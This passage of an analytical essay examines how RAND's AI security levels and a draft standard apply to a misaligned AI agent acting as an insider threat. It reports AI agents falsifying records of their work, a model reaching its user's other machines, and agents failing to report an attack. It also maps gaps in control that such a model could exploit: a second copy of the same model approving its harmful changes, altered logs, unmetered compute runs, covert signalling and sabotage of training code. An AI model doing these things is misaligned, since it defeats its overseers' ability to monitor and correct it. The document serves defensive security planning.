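A measure that works as designed may not cover every goal. Least privilege is the only one of the four measures that does much to prevent sabotage, and it can't stop an agent from misusing the permissions its job requires.

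Reports from colleagues are one security measure that could fail without anyone noticing. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. Companies therefore train staff to report such behaviour. But Wijk and colleagues found no AI agent that reported the attack on Hugging Face to a human.

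Vetting staff is still worthwhile, since people can steal the weights or help a misaligned model, but it doesn't reveal anything about the model itself. The draft standard calls for rescreening staff in the most sensitive posts every 13 months. A developer might replace its main model several times in that period, and each new version would need its own tests.

SL3 also caps how many people may have each kind of access, with 20 allowed to copy the weights. A developer has to decide whether agents count towards these caps. A few dozen agents could use up the whole allowance if they count, but exempting them would leave the largest group of workers in the company without a limit.

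### When physical measures still matter

Guards and locks are still worth having against a model that might find a helper or sponsor, or talk staff into doing something physical. A developer worried only about a model acting alone could spend much less on them.

Some physical objects need protection even if nobody wants to break in. If a cable limits outbound data, a technician who replaces it with a faster one removes the limit. The developer should have a second person confirm any work on that equipment, especially if the request came from an AI agent. Under the draft standard, large transfers between enclaves also travel on encrypted drives, and someone has to check that each one is legitimate.

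Shielding has a more speculative use. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that an advanced model might be able to communicate secretly by varying the electromagnetic signals its hardware gives off. This is one reason they require weight enclaves to use shielded racks that weaken such signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. They cite no case of a model doing this. A developer that already needs shielding against states would get the extra protection at no extra cost, but this possibility alone hardly justifies buying shielding.

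### When both reviewers are the same model

SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful changes. If they make their mistakes independently, together they will miss only 1 per cent. Two copies of one model with the same blind spots might miss close to 10 per cent. If the model is misaligned and the change serves its goals, the second copy may offer no protection.

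Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem for operations on the weights by requiring one of the two approvers to hold the highest of their five staff clearance levels. The same rule could apply to other sensitive changes, with a person giving at least one of the approvals.

Human review is feasible only if the developer selects which changes to review. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents submitted 20,000 code changes a day. Two ten-minute reviews of each would take about 6,700 hours a day, the work of more than 800 full-time reviewers. If only 1 per cent of the changes affected sensitive code, reviewing just those would take about 67 hours a day, which eight or nine people could manage.

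RAND's definition of sensitive code includes code that can access the weights and code that affects the system's security. This makes sense for preventing theft, but it could leave out a script that filters training data or scores a safety test. An AI insider could do serious damage through either kind of script, so a developer worried about sabotage should treat both as sensitive, even though this means more reviews.

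### What a developer has to add

Developers can adapt several measures in RAND's levels to agents. One is least privilege, which appears as early as SL1, where RAND bases permissions on a few broad roles such as engineering and human resources. An agent with the engineering role would have far more access than it needs to fix one bug. The developer could instead let it read three folders, edit one of them and run the relevant tests, with these permissions expiring after two hours. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better permission systems for agents third among priorities in AI security, just ahead of confidential computing.

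**Separate identities.** SL1 also prohibits staff from sharing accounts, and an agent that works under an employee's login is effectively sharing one. Giving the agent its own identity lets the developer see its activity separately in the logs and block it without locking out the employee. It also keeps the agent from automatically having access to everything the employee can reach. OpenAI's long-running model had that kind of access when it connected to its user's other machines. All agents running on the same model should still share one data allowance.

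Separate identities are of little use if agents can alter the logs. For SL4, RAND suggests sending log entries over a one-way connection to a separate network, so that the monitored systems can add entries but can't change old ones. This would have helped in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's agents falsified the records of their work. Such a log can still be incomplete, since it contains only what the developer chose to record, and it is useful only if someone reads it.

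Developers also need to test whether their boundaries hold. The July attack began in test environments that OpenAI believed were isolated. For SL4, RAND proposes placing software in the protected system to constantly try to copy itself and contact an outside address. If it ever succeeds, the developer knows there is a gap. A security team would look for less obvious gaps by hand.

For the most critical hardware, SL5 requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked it ninth in importance, with unauthorised exfiltration as one example of what it could prevent. But a proof covers only the properties in the specification, so proving that a device never exceeds its data limit would not show whether someone had installed a second connection.

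Outbound limits don't stop an unauthorised internal run, so the developer also has to meter its computing power. A simple total could easily miss 100 chips out of 100,000. Matching every busy chip to an approved job would be better. The draft standard's chips could help because they can prove cryptographically which software they are running. The developer could compare that proof with its list of approved jobs and investigate any chip without a match. This would not reveal an approved job doing extra work for the model, so each job also needs its own allowance.

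### What the measures cost in productivity

Many of these measures slow down legitimate work. SL3 rules out popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings, because that software gives users full access to the weights. At SL4, RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms would fail the security review, since they depend on so much outside code. The developer would have to secure them at great expense or build its own. The security team could also veto product decisions.

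At SL5, staff are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical failure. The draft standard also prevents researchers from fixing a training program interactively inside an enclave, because every change must be tested and signed first. It might make training one model across several sites impossible if the sites can exchange large amounts of data only on physical drives.

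In *Security*, a talk given the year before the draft standard, Thiergart (2025) said that the strict separation of information usual in US government insider programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also thought that government clearances took too long and few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. The draft standard addresses the last problem by allowing offices in places such as San Francisco to join the secure network. Those offices would still have to meet the standard's building rules, which generally prohibit windows and wireless devices.

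The experts disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. Some told RAND that the weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces can reduce the conflict between security and productivity, because a researcher who can run an experiment without reading the weights doesn't need permission to read them. They can also help with AI agents, which can work through an inconvenient interface but become less useful if they have to wait for approval.

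### Whether to pay for SL5

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the US government own them. Nevo is also the first author of RAND's report, so the paper is not an independent endorsement of SL5.

Nevo mainly argues that companies will spend too little on security if left to themselves. A developer bears only part of the harm when someone steals or tampers with its model, and it may fall behind if it pays for strong security while its competitors don't. The same reasoning applies to a misaligned model, since much of the damage from an escape could fall on people outside the company. He also argues that the country should develop the necessary tools now, even if it doesn't use all of them immediately, because they would take years to build in an emergency.

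Thiergart doesn't think any system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than people, but she believes strong containment could give people time to find better solutions. This is a reasonable argument for hardware limits on outbound data, which would delay even a very skilled model.

The placement is a weaker argument for buying all of SL5 because of the model alone. Part of the cost goes to armed guards, shielded racks and bodyguards for executives, which do little against an attacker with no physical presence. SL5 also does less to prevent sabotage than a buyer might expect from its price. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't carry out their initial training. These could protect the weights well, but they wouldn't protect the training code, through which an AI insider could influence the next model.

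A developer with no reason to expect a top-priority state attack would get better value from a selection of measures. It could take the hardware data limits, protected logs and confidential computing from SL4, add signed code from the draft standard, and spend the rest of its budget on agent permissions and human review of sensitive changes. A developer that also expects such an attack needs the physical and personnel measures, and most of the cost of SL5 then goes to defending against states.

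Some of these purchases have to start early in either case. RAND generally advises developers to complete one level before investing in the next, but makes an exception for measures with long lead times. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That delay might be acceptable if the threat is a foreign state that hasn't yet broken in. But an AI insider would already be working in the developer's code, and it might be writing some of the software for the new secure network. Developers therefore need to set up permissions, separate identities and protected logs for agents before work on that network begins.
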